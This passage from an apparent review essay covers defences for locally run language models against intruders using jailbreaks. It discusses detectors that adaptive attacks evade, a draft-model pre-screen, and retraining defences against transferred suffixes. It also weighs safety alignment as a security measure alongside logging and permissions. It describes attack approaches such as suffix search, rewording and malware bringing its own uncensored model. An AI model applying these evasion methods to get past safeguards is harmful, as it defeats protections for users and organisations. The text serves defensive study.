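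These results probably overstate how well the filters work, because an attacker who knows about a filter can design an attack to avoid it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks got past every detector tested, even when several worked together. The paper still recommends detectors as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. An intruder who has one fixed jailbreak and doesn't know whether the machine has a filter may well count as unsophisticated. Not knowing about a filter could therefore hinder the intruder more than not knowing the model, but nobody seems to have measured this.

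### Using transfer to catch jailbreaks

Jailbreaks often work on more than one model, so a defender can try a prompt on an expendable model first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that does this. It sends each prompt to a model with about 125 or 135 million parameters, which writes 20 draft replies. Llama Guard 2 then checks the prompt together with each draft. If it flags more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe, the screen rejects the prompt before it reaches the main model.

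A jailbreak can be detected even if it doesn't work on the tiny model every time. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary harmless requests almost never produced unsafe drafts, so even a few unsafe ones among the 20 are a warning sign.

Compared with Llama Guard 2 checking the prompt alone, the better version of the screen reduced missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average, with a 57% reduction for one kind of attack and less than 8% for the other. Compared with letting the main model answer and then checking its reply, the screen reduced misses by 17.4% on average, but the benefit varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.65%. The clearest gain was in speed, as the screen took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to catch a jailbreak, while checking finished replies took over 334 seconds in the slowest case.

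The screen accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2. But these prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, not the alarming-sounding requests that cause most needless refusals.

Cai and colleagues expect that attackers would find it difficult to design prompts that jailbreak the main model but not the tiny one, because the models have different vocabularies, but they didn't test this. Their argument seems reasonable for suffixes, which depend on particular strings of characters, but weaker for jailbreaks in ordinary language. A prompt that works on the main model might be too complicated for a model with 125 million parameters to follow, and the drafts would then look harmless. The screen also relies on an 8-billion-parameter guard, which is more than many laptops could run alongside their main model.

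### Training a model to resist transfer

Two groups have tried to stop transfer by altering the model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) started from the theory that jailbreaks transfer because models organise text in similar ways. They trained a small add-on to make a model's internal activity on harmful prompts less like that of a second, unchanged model, the anchor. The training also pushed the model towards refusing harmful prompts and kept its behaviour on harmless ones roughly the same. It needed only 30 harmful prompts and no examples of jailbreaks, and took 15 to 30 minutes on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory.

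They then tested five models on 2,000 prompts with suffixes made on 20 source models. The success rate for suffixes from other models fell to between 0% and 1.1%. For Mistral, it fell from about 36% to about 1%. On OR-Bench's hardest harmless requests, the change in refusal rate ranged from a 7.7-point drop to a 6.2-point rise. Results were worse on another set of harmless requests, where Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points.

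Other defences also blocked transferred suffixes but did more damage. Wertheizer and colleagues found that Circuit Breaker turned 77.1% of Llama 3's answers to the harmless requests in OR-Bench, which sound dangerous, into gibberish. Xu and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced the same model's accuracy, probably because they tested it on subjects such as logic and mathematics.

AnchorRep works well against these suffixes, but the experiments don't establish that it works by making models less alike. When Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral without the part that does this, the suffixes still failed every time. However, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests was 32.4 points higher, so making models less alike may mainly prevent excessive caution. Their data also give mixed support to the theory that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer. Greater similarity went with more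 transfer between models of the same family (correlation 0.91) but less between models of different families (−0.34).

The defence is weaker against other kinds of attack. When attackers worked directly on the defended models, it lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack and raised it in none. But one attack that rewords requests still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 50% without the defence. Attacks that feed numbers straight into the model still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, although software that can only send text couldn't use them.

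As a side effect, defended models often gave fluent but unusable replies, such as descriptions of invented devices. This might be useful against an intruder, because malware that only checks for a refusal could treat such a reply as a success and end up with code that doesn't work.

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), later renamed Snare, trains models to disrupt computer searches for jailbreak suffixes. The search tends either to get stuck on suffixes that don't work or to find one containing rare marker tokens that a simple check can recognise. The add-on takes up about 16 MB and doesn't slow the model's replies.

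Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% in their abstract, but their results table gives 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%. They also count a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contains the markers, even when the model gives a harmful answer. They report 124 successful jailbreaks, of which 109 were traceable. If these come from all 15 combinations of model and attack, with 100 requests each, the models gave harmful answers about 8% of the time. That is still a large improvement on 53%, but the 1% figure applies only if something on the machine checks for the markers and blocks the prompt.

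Suffixes made on the public version of a model never worked on the specially trained copy. This matters to an owner because copies of the same pretrained model normally share nearly all their weaknesses. The training deliberately creates a kind of ignorance, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing the model's name and practising on the public release. Du and colleagues didn't test whether suffixes from other model families work on a protected model. They tested only the reverse, whether suffixes made on protected models work on other families, and the results were mixed.

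TrapSuffix also applies only to attacks that search for suffixes step by step. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover jailbreaks that rely on meaning. Both defences require the model's owner to retrain it, which few people running a chatbot on their laptop are likely to do.

### Is safety alignment a security feature?

Oesch and colleagues argue that organisations should treat a local model's safety alignment as part of their security, and an uncensored model as a risk comparable to installed development tools. The alternative view is that an intruder with access to the machine can bypass refusals in too many ways for them to count as security.

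Filters and safety reminders usually sit outside the model, so software that contacts the model directly, rather than through the application, may bypass them. This strengthens the case for safety alignment, because the tendency to refuse is stored in the model's parameters and applies however a request arrives.

A more serious objection is that malware could bring its own model instead of jailbreaking an unknown one. The most common uncensored models have 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and a computer that already runs a local model can probably run one of those as well. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) points out that the large local models used in earlier demonstrations need server-class hardware, which makes them impractical to carry inside malware, but those were versions of gpt-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The same paper studies whether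 models with only millions of parameters could be useful to malware. If they could, most of the hardware obstacle would disappear.

The intruder is hindered more by how conspicuous a new model is, since it is normally a download of several gigabytes. One more model may attract no attention where staff regularly download them, but an uncensored one should stand out if the organisation allows only approved models. In that case, the refusals of the approved models protect more.

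The hardest objection to answer is that many requests useful to an intruder don't look malicious, including most of those in the Oak Ridge demonstration. So a strict model protects its owner only when the intruder has to ask for something openly harmful.

Safety alignment is therefore a limited security feature. It makes some attacks less reliable and pushes others towards methods that are easier to detect, but an organisation can't rely on it to stop an intruder from doing harm. The advice against uncensored models is sounder, because most organisations lose little by switching to an ordinary model, and an intruder then has to find a jailbreak for openly harmful requests.

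### Access, logs and permissions

Some defences don't depend on what the model refuses. The simplest is requiring a password for the model, which would stop strangers from using a server left open to the internet. It would be less effective against the Oak Ridge intruder, who may have the same access to the model as the user whose account they are using.

Logging makes an attack easier to notice. Oesch and colleagues recommend recording every prompt and reply, along with the user, time and session details, and raising an alert for unusual activity, such as a burst of requests for code or use at strange hours. Fleshman and Lucas also note that defenders have to look for suspicious behaviour when attackers use legitimate tools. Logging would make it riskier for an intruder not to know the model, since each failed jailbreak would leave a record. But many people run models locally to keep sensitive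 material private, and a complete log would be another copy to protect.

Oesch and colleagues also suggest letting users switch off code generation, which would suit an office that uses a model only to summarise documents, and blocking generated code that uses common administration tools. Blocking that code would frustrate the programmers and system administrators who are most likely to have a local model. The paper doesn't test any of its recommendations, so their error rates are unknown.

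Limits on what software can do are firmer than attempts to judge what a request means. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a filter can misjudge whether a prompt is malicious because the question is open-ended, but the operating system can enforce a definite rule about whether a program may delete a file. Even a completely compromised model can't send data out if it has no connection.

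Oesch and colleagues apply this idea to the model, recommending that it have access only to the tools it needs. That is sensible for agents, but it wouldn't have stopped their own demonstration, in which the model only wrote the code and the intruder's software ran it with the user's permissions. The limits therefore have to cover the user's account and the programs running in it, as well as the model. If the account had been able to read the training data but not change it, the deletion would have failed, regardless of which model wrote the code or how readily it complied.
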